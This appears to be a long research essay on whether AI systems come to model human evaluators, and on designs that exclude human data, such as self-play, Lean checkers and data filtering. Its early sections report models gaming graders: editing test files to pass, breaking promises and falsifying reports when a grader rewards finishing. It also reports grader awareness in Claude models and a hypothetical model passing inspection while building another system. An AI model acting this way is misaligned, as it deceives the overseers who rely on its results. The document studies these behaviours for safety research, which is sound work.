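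Ordinary tests can't distinguish a model that does what its developers want from one that does what its grader rewards, because the two usually behave the same way. Stating a conflicting preference in the prompt doesn't work well either, because models may treat the prompt as a test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

The researchers therefore taught the models false facts by training them further on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents described what a grader or another party preferred, but never how an AI behaved, so that the model couldn't just copy the behaviour. Each set contained about 4,600 documents.

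Their first attempts described one party's preference at a time and failed. One model was trained to please OpenAI's leadership. It read that European law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. A model might similarly follow a grader's preference because it assumes users share that preference.

They solved this by setting two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred some feature f and that another party, such as users, preferred its opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of outputs with feature f, the *grader gap* is

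R(grader prefers f, other party prefers the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, other party prefers f).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader, and a negative gap means it follows the other party. If the documents only make f more familiar, both copies should use f more, and the effect cancels out.

For most comparisons, the researchers used a version of the difference in log-odds, because a rate already near 0 or 100 per cent can't move much further.

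### Following the grader more as training goes on

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run included no safety training, so these were not the versions the public used.

The experiment began with three coding style choices that have no right answer: whether to build lists with a compact expression or a loop, use single or double quotation marks, and handle errors gracefully or let the program fail at once. The parties were an automated code grader, users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. Each checkpoint had 36 retrained copies, one for each combination of the six pairs of parties, three features and two directions.

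Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The rise was large on short programming tasks and on a test about promises, but smaller and sometimes uncertain on two other tests examined in detail.

The promise test also measures honesty. The model needs a certain tool to finish a coding task, but gets access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model received new documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while the leadership demanded honesty. The other copy received documents stating the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise. The last column gives the odds of a broken promise for the first copy divided by the odds for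 the second.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents. Documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing therefore changed little, while documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty nearly ended the promise-breaking. Both sets made the early checkpoint more honest, perhaps because both discussed honesty at length. The pattern was the same in a second test, in which the model had to falsify a regulatory report or face bad consequences.

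This is close to the test of changing the evaluator after training stops. The documents altered the weights, but no grader rewarded anything during that process. If the weights had held only fixed habits that once earned reward, there would be no reason for those habits to change when the model read that the grader rewarded something else. So the late checkpoint's weights must have contained something that connects information about a grader to behaviour.

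*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, gives a simpler example that needed no documents. A late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

### Does the gap measure what it should?

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured party each time. For the grader-pleasing model, the gap between graders and users was 81 percentage points on tasks involving lists and loops.

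The results for the user-pleasing model were less clear. On the other three tests, it still slightly favoured the grader when user and grader conflicted, though less than the original model did. The researchers attribute this to training that was too weak to reverse the original model's tendency to favour graders. If so, the method is better at showing that a model has changed than at showing which side it ends up favouring.

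A harder check used two models that the researchers hadn't made. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained them on coding tasks where automatic tests decided the reward, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On lists and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had separately got the impression that Kimi had absorbed the training less deeply. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had probably learned something more general than how to edit them.

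All the evidence about change over time comes from a single training run, and the rise might have other explanations. Later checkpoints might be better at absorbing documents, or they might reason for longer and so have more chances to recall them. Højmark and colleagues examined both explanations and found them inadequate, and the small changes in pairs without the grader are also evidence against them. Subtle differences between the documents about each party are harder to rule out, but every checkpoint received the same documents, so those differences alone wouldn't produce a rise.

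Knowing that a model follows the grader's preferences also doesn't tell us why. It might value approval itself, or want approval to protect some other aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that an AI might instead want reinforcement for each action, or want developers to deploy it regardless of its reward. An AI that wanted to be deployed would benefit from modeling the people who choose which system to deploy, as well as the grader.

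### Grader awareness inside Claude

Højmark and colleagues used behaviour to infer what their models held. Anthropic has looked for the same thing in the internal activity of its Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports on the company's pre-release tests. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, a monitor detected signs of grader awareness in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

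*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced one tool for this, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models. The first turns a piece of a network's internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which turns out to make the descriptions informative. The tool revealed unspoken reasoning about grading in training transcripts of another model, Claude Mythos Preview.

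The descriptions can include false details, so they need checking. One way to check a description is to edit it, convert the original and edited versions back into activity, and add the difference to the network. In a toy setting, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to change which responses Claude Opus 4.6 took to be the rewarded ones.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that probes found differences in the network's activity between training tasks that were easy to exploit and those that were not, and that these differences grew during training. When researchers suppressed the activity associated with a grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This meets the internal-use condition because the information was present and the network used it.

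The card also gives reasons to interpret this cautiously. Most of the awareness looked like a passive belief that someone would grade the work, and only some of it looked like an attempt to satisfy the grader. Suppressing the awareness mainly reduced habits of style and presentation, and the researchers saw no large increase in bad behaviour. Making the training tasks look more like real use changed some of the same coding habits but reduced grader awareness only modestly, if at all, so those habits must also have other causes.

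The grader-related activity was weaker when people used the model than in the relevant training tasks, but the weights were the same in both settings. A representation that is mostly inactive after release can still become active when part of a user's request resembles a graded task.

### A place to put information about a grader

Neither line of evidence shows that the weights held an accurate record of any real grader's preferences. The late o3 checkpoint followed a preference for single quotation marks that its real grader may never have had. It seems to have learned something closer to a general rule of finding out what the grader wants and then doing it. The weights held that rule, but the information about what the grader wants could come from any source, including invented documents or a stray line in a prompt.

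This favours the joint view, but with more of the human model in the weights than in the robot hand's case. The hand's fixed pose can please only the viewers who trained it, whereas a rule that takes the grader's wishes as an input can adapt to a new grader as soon as information about that grader is available. This ability to adapt is what worried Kumar and Garrabrant when they wrote about manipulation.

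One reason to doubt that a restricted prover would acquire such a rule is that the models in these studies had read about graders. Their training text included a great deal about tests, marking and probably the training of AI systems, so reinforcement learning could strengthen an existing idea of a grader that was already connected to many others. A prover that had read only formal proofs would have no such idea to strengthen. It might learn to respond to a rater's name, but it couldn't learn a new rater's tastes by reading about them.

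AlphaProof's training text lies between these cases. Code often comes with tests and comments, and mathematical writing includes exercises and marking schemes, so a network might learn something about assessment from either. It is unknown whether that is enough for it to learn a general rule about graders. One could test this by describing invented marking schemes to provers trained on different kinds of text and measuring how much their results differ.

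The second reason is that the graders were largely automated. The invented documents described an automatic code grader, and the cheating models had learned from automatic tests. A model of such a grader is a human model only to the extent that people's choices shaped the tests. In the o3 study, training made the models more responsive to the grader but had much less effect on how they handled conflicts between users and leadership, both of which were made up of people. Learning to score well with an automatic grader apparently doesn't require learning much about people.

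This is less reassuring where the grader is a reward model that predicts human ratings. Højmark and colleagues count reward models as graders, and a system that worked out what such a model scores highly would also be working out what the raters favoured. Nobody has yet published a grader-gap measurement on a prover that human experts rated, though that measurement would be the most relevant to the argument about restricted systems.

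### When training stops, and when it continues

Once training stops, a habit in the weights can't change. If the mathematicians who use a prover start to prefer short proofs, a prover that learned to write long ones will keep writing them. A system with a general rule about graders can still adapt to new information within a conversation or task, but it loses what it learned when that ends unless it has some form of memory.

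Discarding the reward model at this point removes the most convenient record of the raters' preferences, but anyone with both the starting and finished weights can still recover much of their ranking. Developers who release both sets of weights, as happens with many open models, have in effect released part of the training loop.

Training sometimes continues after people stop giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start, using a program in place of the human rater. The policy then changed, reached situations that the comparisons hadn't covered, and kept optimising a reward model that was no longer accurate there. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. A reward model describes evaluators' reactions to the outputs they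 have seen, so it predicts their reactions less accurately as the policy's outputs change.

If developers keep training a released system on users' reactions, such as approvals, complaints or edits to its proofs, the users become evaluators. The weights and training loop together can then follow users' tastes as they change, even if the weights never contain more than a fixed habit, because each update replaces that habit with a slightly different one.

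Training may be slow to adapt a solver to new evaluators. In the earlier example, a single weight sets the probability q that the solver writes a long proof when stuck. If the rater's taste reverses, the average update is proportional to q(1 − q), so it is tiny when q is near 1. With small updates, a solver that starts at q = 0.99 needs about eight times as many to fall to 0.5 as one that starts at 0.9, and a solver that starts at 0.999 needs about 76 times as many. The more closely training has fitted a solver to one set of evaluators, the longer the solver will keep suiting them after they are replaced.

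Continued training also affects audits. An auditor who approves a prover in January has examined the January weights. By June, thousands of users may have rewarded proofs they found convincing, and many of these users will be less able than the auditor to spot a gap. If the auditor shares their blind spots, a second audit will be weaker evidence than the first, even though nobody has trained the prover on the auditor's verdicts.

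## Designs that replace people with games, simulators and checkers

A prover can adapt to people's blind spots only if people's reactions or writing reach it. Developers can keep the reactions out by using something other than human judgment to score its output. The rules of a game determine who won, a laboratory measurement shows whether a prediction was right, and the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a proof. A few systems have also learned without any human examples. The clearest comparison is in the board game Go, where Google DeepMind built one champion-beating program from human games and a later one without them.

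### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained the first program, AlphaGo, in three stages:

1. A network learned to predict people's moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, it was right 57 per cent of the time.
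2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, and the update rule strengthened the moves that led to wins. The copy then beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games.
3. A separate network learned from the self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position.

During a game, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations, using one network to propose moves and another to help evaluate the resulting positions. The network that imitated people proposed better moves for this search than the stronger self-play network did, so AlphaGo used a model of human players every time it chose a move. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on a single best one.

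AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, started from random weights and never saw a human game. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a single network looks at the board and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. Before each move in self-play, a search guided by the network runs 1,600 simulations and produces better probabilities, π. At the end of the game, the rules give a result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then minimises

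(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the possible moves, θ stands for the weights and c is a small constant. The first term trains the network to predict the winner, and the second trains it to guess immediately what the search took 1,600 simulations to find. The third discourages large weights. A better network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. Nothing in the formula depends on a person.

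After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a later program whose training had started from human games.

Neither match isolates the effect of human data, because the older programs also used features that people had designed by hand. The researchers also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's purely to imitate human games, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect either, because the imitating network had no self-play. The results show that a program can far surpass people at Go without their games, but not how much the games would have helped or hurt an otherwise identical program.

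### Predicting professionals without seeing their games

Silver and colleagues also tested how well the networks predicted professional games:

| Network | Moves predicted correctly | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, larger, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

AlphaGo Zero predicted professionals' moves about half the time, although it had no information about any human player. Random guessing would be right about 0.4 per cent of the time. AlphaGo Zero probably did so well because both it and professionals often choose the best move. Success at predicting people is therefore poor evidence that a system has a human model, unless it can also predict their mistakes or their choices between equally good moves.

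Training on human games raised move-prediction accuracy by about five percentage points for a network of the same size. This is a rough estimate of what the network learned about players beyond good play. It may be too low because the training games came from amateurs, whose moves the network predicted more accurately, at 60.4 per cent. Comparing both networks on amateur games would be a better test.

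The self-taught networks predicted the winner better than the human-trained network did, according to the paper's figures, although its text states the opposite. The difference probably has little to do with knowledge of people, because the human-trained network was trained with only a hundredth of the usual weight on predicting the winner.

A network that has learned nothing from people can still make some of the same mistakes, because some positions are hard for everyone. But AlphaGo Zero's difficulties differed from those of human players. It learned about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn about them early. It also rediscovered standard corner sequences and later favored variations that professionals had not known. Such differences are useful for auditing because they make the system and the auditor less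 likely to make the same mistakes.

People still supplied the rules of Go, the symmetries of the board and a network design borrowed from image recognition. But checkpoints were selected automatically. Each new one played 400 games against the best so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55 per cent. An equally strong checkpoint would pass this test by luck about 2 per cent of the time. Another program tuned the search settings to win more games. The developers chose the overall design after years of work on earlier versions. Because they could judge it by whether it won, their choices probably conveyed very little about their tastes in Go.

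### The people behind AlphaFold's measurements

Garrabrant wondered whether AI could do superhuman scientific work without people. Shah thought it almost certainly could and gave AlphaFold as an example, but would have bet against training a system this way to reason well about science in general.

AlphaFold, also from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned from roughly 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental results. Training compares the predicted atom positions with those in the archive, so nobody rates the predictions.

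People chose which proteins to measure, and they favoured ones that matter to medicine or form crystals easily. Learning this preference would do little to improve AlphaFold's predictions, because it is given the sequence and predicts only the shape. But the preference affects which proteins it predicts reliably, and may also hide its errors, because new test structures tend to come from the same kinds of protein.

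Human habits can enter more directly through the archived protein shapes. Suppose an enzyme is open on its own but closes around a drug, and drug researchers nearly always crystallise it with the drug. If 80 per cent of its archived structures are closed, a system that sees only the sequence will do best in training by predicting the closed shape, even if the enzyme is usually open in the body. The prediction then partly reflects the researchers' habit. An outsider who knew the chemistry could infer that habit from the prediction, which would make the prediction a very small tacit model of the people who produced the data.

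Experimenters also interpret their measurements. In X-ray crystallography, they fit a model of the atoms to a map of where the electrons are, and parts of that map can be too blurred to show where the atoms belong. If experimenters tend to resolve the ambiguity in the same way, AlphaFold can learn their convention. Developers could look for this by comparing predictions with the original maps instead of the finished structures.

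These habits concern proteins and laboratory practice, so they give AlphaFold almost nothing it could use to manipulate anyone. They matter more for audits, because a laboratory that checks AlphaFold with the usual drug in the crystal will confirm the closed shape, while one that leaves the drug out may not.

### Provers that start from axioms

Mathematics looks like a natural place to repeat AlphaGo Zero's success, with Lean's rules in place of the rules of Go. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes MINIMO, a system that takes a similar approach with a different proof checker. Its network starts from random weights and is given only the axioms of one area (logic, arithmetic or group theory).

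In MINIMO, the same network invents statements and tries to prove them. Grammatical rules limit its output to well-formed statements, so even an untrained network can produce some. The checker verifies each proof, and training pushes the network towards statements that are hard for it but that it can still prove. At first it proves only 10 to 20 per cent of them. MINIMO also learns from failed attempts by looking for anything the network proved along the way. A failed attempt at 2 + 1 = 0 might prove 2 + 1 = 3, and training then treats that as the original goal. Without this step, the network ended up proposing only easy statements.

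MINIMO improved at proving theorems from a logic textbook and a Lean teaching game, although it had trained on neither. But its proofs stayed short. In group theory, the longest grew from four steps to nine, and the statement that needed nine was

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))),

where e is the identity element, so multiplying by it changes nothing. MINIMO had made its problems harder mainly by making them longer. It could not save a theorem and use it in later proofs, which is how mathematicians build up to deeper results.

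Poesia and colleagues also point out that a game of Go always starts from the same position and ends with a winner, whereas the rules of mathematics don't determine which statements are worth proving. Chen and Li (2026) write in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that systems that set their own problems tend to invent artificially complicated theorems. They propose rewarding diversity, measured by how theorems connect to one another. This requires no human examples, but mathematicians would still have to judge whether the resulting theorems were more interesting.

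A narrower subject makes it easier to do without human writing. AlphaGeometry, another Google DeepMind system, learned from hundreds of millions of geometry problems that a program had generated and solved from the axioms. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaGeometry's successor, AlphaGeometry 2, trained from scratch on more synthetic data and could solve 83 per cent of the Olympiad geometry problems of the previous 25 years. So a system trained without human text can reach a high level in mathematics, at least where people can write a program that generates good problems.

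### Strong provers that start from human text

AlphaProof covers much more of mathematics than AlphaGeometry 2, but it learned from human-written text, proofs and problems before and during its training with Lean. For the hardest contest problems, it also generated variations of each problem and trained on them until it found a solution, which took up to three days. Lean graded these attempts too, so the extra training used no human ratings.

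Some of the strongest provers of 2026 rely on people even more. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. A much simpler system, in which a language model writes proofs and Lean checks them, solved the same Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones. The language model in AlphaProof Nexus is Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder. Google trains its Gemini models for general use, with human writing and human preferences.

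In *MerLean-Prover*, Li, Zhu and Ren (2026) go further and do no training of their own. Their system uses general language models to plan a proof, check the plan and write the Lean code, and it revises the plan when an attempt fails. It solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. By September 2026, several provers had also solved all 672 problems in *PutnamBench*, a collection of older Putnam problems in Lean, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026). One of these provers uses the general model DeepSeek V4.

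MerLean-Prover uses Lean to accept or reject proofs, but not to update the model's weights. A mathematician can still rerun the Lean kernel, so Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits hardly applies to the correctness of the proofs. Their worry about manipulation fully applies, because the system contains whatever its language model has learned about people. A checker can therefore make a system's results trustworthy without making the system domain-restricted.

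The table compares the systems channel by channel. "Narrowed" means that some information about people can get through, but much less than through an open channel.

| System | Human ratings | Human-written or human-produced data | Human choice among systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Closed | Open: 30 million positions from human games | Narrowed: developers judged designs largely by wins |
| AlphaGo Zero | Closed | Closed, apart from the rules | Narrowed: people chose the design, games chose the checkpoints |
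| AlphaFold | Closed | Narrowed: people selected and interpreted the measurements | Narrowed: developers judged designs by measured accuracy |
| MINIMO | Closed | Closed, apart from the axioms | Narrowed: people chose the design and what counts as a good problem |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Closed | Narrowed: people wrote the problem generator | Narrowed: past Olympiad problems measured progress |
| AlphaProof | Closed, though designers penalised long proofs | Open: text, code, proofs and problems | Narrowed: developers could count solved problems |
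| AlphaProof Nexus | Open, through Gemini | Open, through Gemini | Open, through Gemini |
| MerLean-Prover | Open, through its language models | Open, through its language models | Open, through its language models |

The last channel stays open in every system, because people designed the system and decided which results to pursue. An objective score narrows that channel considerably, because developers who keep the version that wins the most games or proves the most theorems are choosing mainly for quality.

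### Turning an aim into a score

All these designs need a task that a machine can score. Go required only a small change to its scoring. Under the usual human rules, the score is unclear if a game stops before the players have settled who owns which territory, so AlphaGo Zero trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives any final position a definite result.

Mathematics requires more care, because Lean can check only that a proof establishes the statement it was given. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. This version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. An expert would soon notice the error, and no proof of the statement could pass the checker. A faulty statement that happened to be true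 would be more troublesome, because Lean would accept a proof of the wrong statement.

Longer statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, in Lean. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, nobody its author had met claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, a set of exceptional cases. The post also examines a large release of AI-written mathematics by OpenAI, in which 290 theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

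With Lean, people therefore judge the theorem's statement instead of its proof. This is fairly harmless if they write the statements themselves. Errors in AlphaProof's translated practice problems didn't corrupt its rewards either, because Lean graded proofs of the translated statements, even when the translations were wrong. But if developers trained a system to translate theorems and rewarded it for translations that mathematicians approved, it could learn from those ratings which mistranslations mathematicians tend to miss, even if Lean still checked every proof.

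The checker is also a human product. According to the Xena post, Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let it accept an invalid proof. A prover rewarded for whatever Lean's kernel accepts could learn to exploit such a bug, and it would then be fitting a mistake by Lean's programmers. They can fix that mistake permanently, which they couldn't do with a rater's taste.

Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, and Lean doesn't measure how well a proof explains that. Xena describes Anthropic's AI-generated, 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof may leave no doubt that the theorem is true, but few people would learn much from reading it. Developers who wanted clearer proofs could reward short ones, as AlphaProof's developers did, but a short proof can be obscure. To train directly for clarity, they would probably need people to say which explanations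 helped them.

Mass transit, Kumar and Garrabrant's own example, is harder still. Developers could replace the engineers' opinions with a simulator, a program that imitates the city and measures how well each design works. A simulator for a bridge needs little more than physics, but one for a transit system also has to predict how long passengers will wait, how far they will walk and when they will give up and drive. A system that learned to plan well in such a simulator would have to learn how the simulated passengers behave, and if they were realistic, it would be learning about people.

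Someone also has to decide how much a faster journey is worth compared with a demolished neighbourhood. This is information about what people want, which Shah argued any useful system needs. Engineers can write it into the score in advance without necessarily revealing which flaws they would overlook. But they might dislike the first designs, adjust the score and rerun the system until the designs looked right. That would be outer-loop optimisation, and the engineers' blind spots would gradually shape a score that was supposed to replace their judgement.

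## Designs that filter or hide information about people

When a task has no score that developers can write down in advance, or a system needs human-written data to become capable, developers can still try to limit what the system learns about people. They can train it only on technical subjects, remove text that would teach it about people, or organise human ratings so that they reveal less about the raters.

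### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, describes a plan called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal activity to make sure it wasn't modelling anything else. Like Kumar and Garrabrant, Hubinger argues that a model that doesn't represent human behaviour in detail should be much worse at tricking people.

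The restricted problems would keep out most information about people, and the inspection would catch the rest. As Garrabrant suggested, inspectors could treat any sign of thinking about people as an alarm.

Hubinger had serious doubts about the plan. Even with ideal training, the best STEM AI would probably come into conflict with people, because aims such as acquiring resources help with almost any goal. Safety would then depend on the inspection, but a model that reasons only about its own subject could pass it and still design a second model that reasons about other things. Hubinger suggested either preventing the model from developing any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or keeping such a search within the immediate task. Excluding information about people might make both easier, since a system that models agents may be more likely to become an agent itself.

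A STEM AI could still be very useful, for example by helping to cure major diseases. But it couldn't help researchers make other AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about what people want. Hubinger feared that it would speed up technological progress, including progress toward more dangerous AI, without making that AI any safer.

Hubinger also left open whether restricted training could keep up with other methods. Several of the strongest provers of 2026 rely on general language models, which is a discouraging sign.

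### Two ways to answer a question

In 2021, Paul Christiano analysed whether hiding facts about people could solve a problem in training AI systems to answer questions.

A system trained to match mathematicians' judgments of whether proofs are complete could learn to report whether a proof has a gap, which Christiano calls the *intended policy*, or to predict whether a mathematician would report one, which is the *instrumental policy*. Suppose 30 of 1,000 training proofs omit only the case n = 0, and the mathematicians overlook all 30 but make no other mistakes. The intended policy then matches 970 of their answers, while the instrumental policy matches all 1,000. Training will favour the instrumental policy unless it is harder to learn.

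Hiding facts about people is meant to make it harder for an AI system to model them. Whether this works depends on how the system would learn to predict people's answers, and Christiano considered two ways it could do so.

A system could reuse a model of people that it had already built for another purpose. A language model trained on millions of arguments has already learned a lot about how readers react, and only has to apply that to the question. Hiding all information about people would solve this part of the problem completely, because the system would have no such model to reuse. But Christiano expected some information to leak in, because anything people make reveals something about how they reason and which concepts they find natural. That information helps to predict people's answers, but may not help to answer honestly. Training might therefore produce a policy somewhere between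 predicting people's answers and answering honestly, which uses the leaked information. Christiano thought a moderate leak might be harmless, but was uncomfortable about relying on that.

A system could also use the training answers to work out how people see the world, then translate its own picture of the world into theirs. Hiding information about people can't prevent this. Even if developers deleted all text about mathematicians, the 30 wrong answers would still show that these mathematicians don't count a missing n = 0 as a gap. Correct answers also show which distinctions people make.

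Christiano's more general objection is that this is security through obscurity, since the design is safe only while a fixed set of facts stays hidden from a system that keeps getting better at working things out. Christiano saw more promise in involving other AI systems in training, so that the process stayed too complicated for the trained system to predict as it improved. Overall, though, Christiano preferred methods that would work even if the system understood people and its own training well. Hiding information does defeat some specific arguments for why honest answering is hard to train, so Christiano was willing to return to it if everything else failed.

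The objection is weaker for a prover graded by Lean. It never trains on people's verdicts, so it can't use them to infer how people judge proofs, and the leaks are the only remaining problem. A prover graded by experts has both problems.

### Testing for a fact that never varies

Developers who hide facts about people will want to check that the facts stay hidden. One approach is to train a second network, the adversary, to extract a hidden fact from the main network's internal activity. Training then penalises the main network whenever the adversary succeeds.

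This test works only for a fact that varies. If a coin toss decides which of two raters marks each batch, an adversary with no evidence will name the right rater half the time, so a better score reveals a leak. But "mathematicians overlook n = 0" is either true in every batch or false in every batch. If it is true, an adversary that always answers "yes" will always be right, without reading anything from the network. Evaluator-specific information has the same limitation, because a fact that never varies has no entropy. Making such a fact vary would require running the whole training process in many worlds where people are different, which, as Christiano points out, developers can't do.

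Developers could instead train the adversary on questions about people and try to stop it from learning the answers itself. With enough training, it would memorise them. Severely limiting its training or computing power might prevent this, but the main network could then store the facts in a form that the adversary was too weak to read.

The inspection in STEM AI has a similar difficulty. To build a probe that detects representations of people, developers need examples of networks that contain them. Those examples would probably come from ordinary language models, and a restricted model might represent people quite differently.

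### What filtering removes

Experiments on data filtering test the more modest idea that a model stays ignorant of a subject if developers remove that subject from its training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion fragments of text. Another language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The stronger of two filters then removed every training document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training.

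A model can score 46 per cent on the standard test of this knowledge by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so O'Brien and colleagues also had the models evaluate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models were substantially resistant to this training, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms.

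Filtering removed facts from the models, but they could use those facts immediately when documents in the prompt supplied them. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the relevant abstract.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual fragments of training text instead of whole documents, because models can learn from stray pieces. GPT-2, an earlier language model, picked up basic French from occasional quotations in English pages. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model filtered by fragment predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents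 were removed, the equivalent was about 1/30. The model filtered by fragment also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering worked better as models got larger.

Even so, the filtered models could distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well as unfiltered ones. They did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so they probably detected medical text only because it was unfamiliar. A prover filtered this way might also detect that a passage is about people while having little information about how people think.

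Besides filtering out text on a subject, developers can train a model to perform worse on it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model on medical text, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical training text as a model trained only on filtered text. O'Brien and colleagues had less success adding documents with false biology to the training data. The documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they still exposed the models to the subject.

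Filtering is already used in at least one restricted domain. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants) from its training data.

If developers could filter out information about people as thoroughly as information about medicine, a later round of expert ratings probably wouldn't restore much detailed knowledge. Fifty thousand ratings contain at most a few kilobytes of information about a rater, far less than the 305 million text fragments that O'Brien and colleagues used. Prompts would be a larger risk. A user who pastes in a referee's report gives the prover information about how that referee reads, and filtering wouldn't stop the prover from using it.

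### Why people are harder to filter out than medicine

A filter can remove medical text from a theorem prover's training data because medicine has its own vocabulary and the prover doesn't need that text. But the prover may need mathematical text, all of which carries traces of the people who wrote it. A filter can't delete some of these traces, such as which steps a mathematician skipped, because no passage contains them.

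Filters are also built to recognise facts about a subject. Rathi and Radford point out that some text improves a model's ability in a subject without containing any knowledge of it, and their classifier would miss such text. Their filtering still removed most medical ability, but when the subject is people, the text that a filter misses could contain most of the information.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest another reason. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require such knowledge.

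Some knowledge of people is concentrated in particular texts, and some is spread thinly across many. A filter could remove psychology textbooks, sales manuals, biographies and novels, and with them much of what a system would need to manipulate someone. A reader's habit of accepting certain gaps in proofs is harder to filter out, because almost every proof contains a little evidence of it. Filtering therefore addresses Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about manipulation better than their worry about audits.

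Developers could try rewriting the data instead of removing it. A program could strip the comments from formal proofs, rename the variables and restate each proof in a standard form. Developers could then test whether a classifier still recognised the authors. Because this test relies on differences between authors, it wouldn't detect a habit that all mathematicians share, and the rewriting might well preserve such a habit.

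### Modelling people openly

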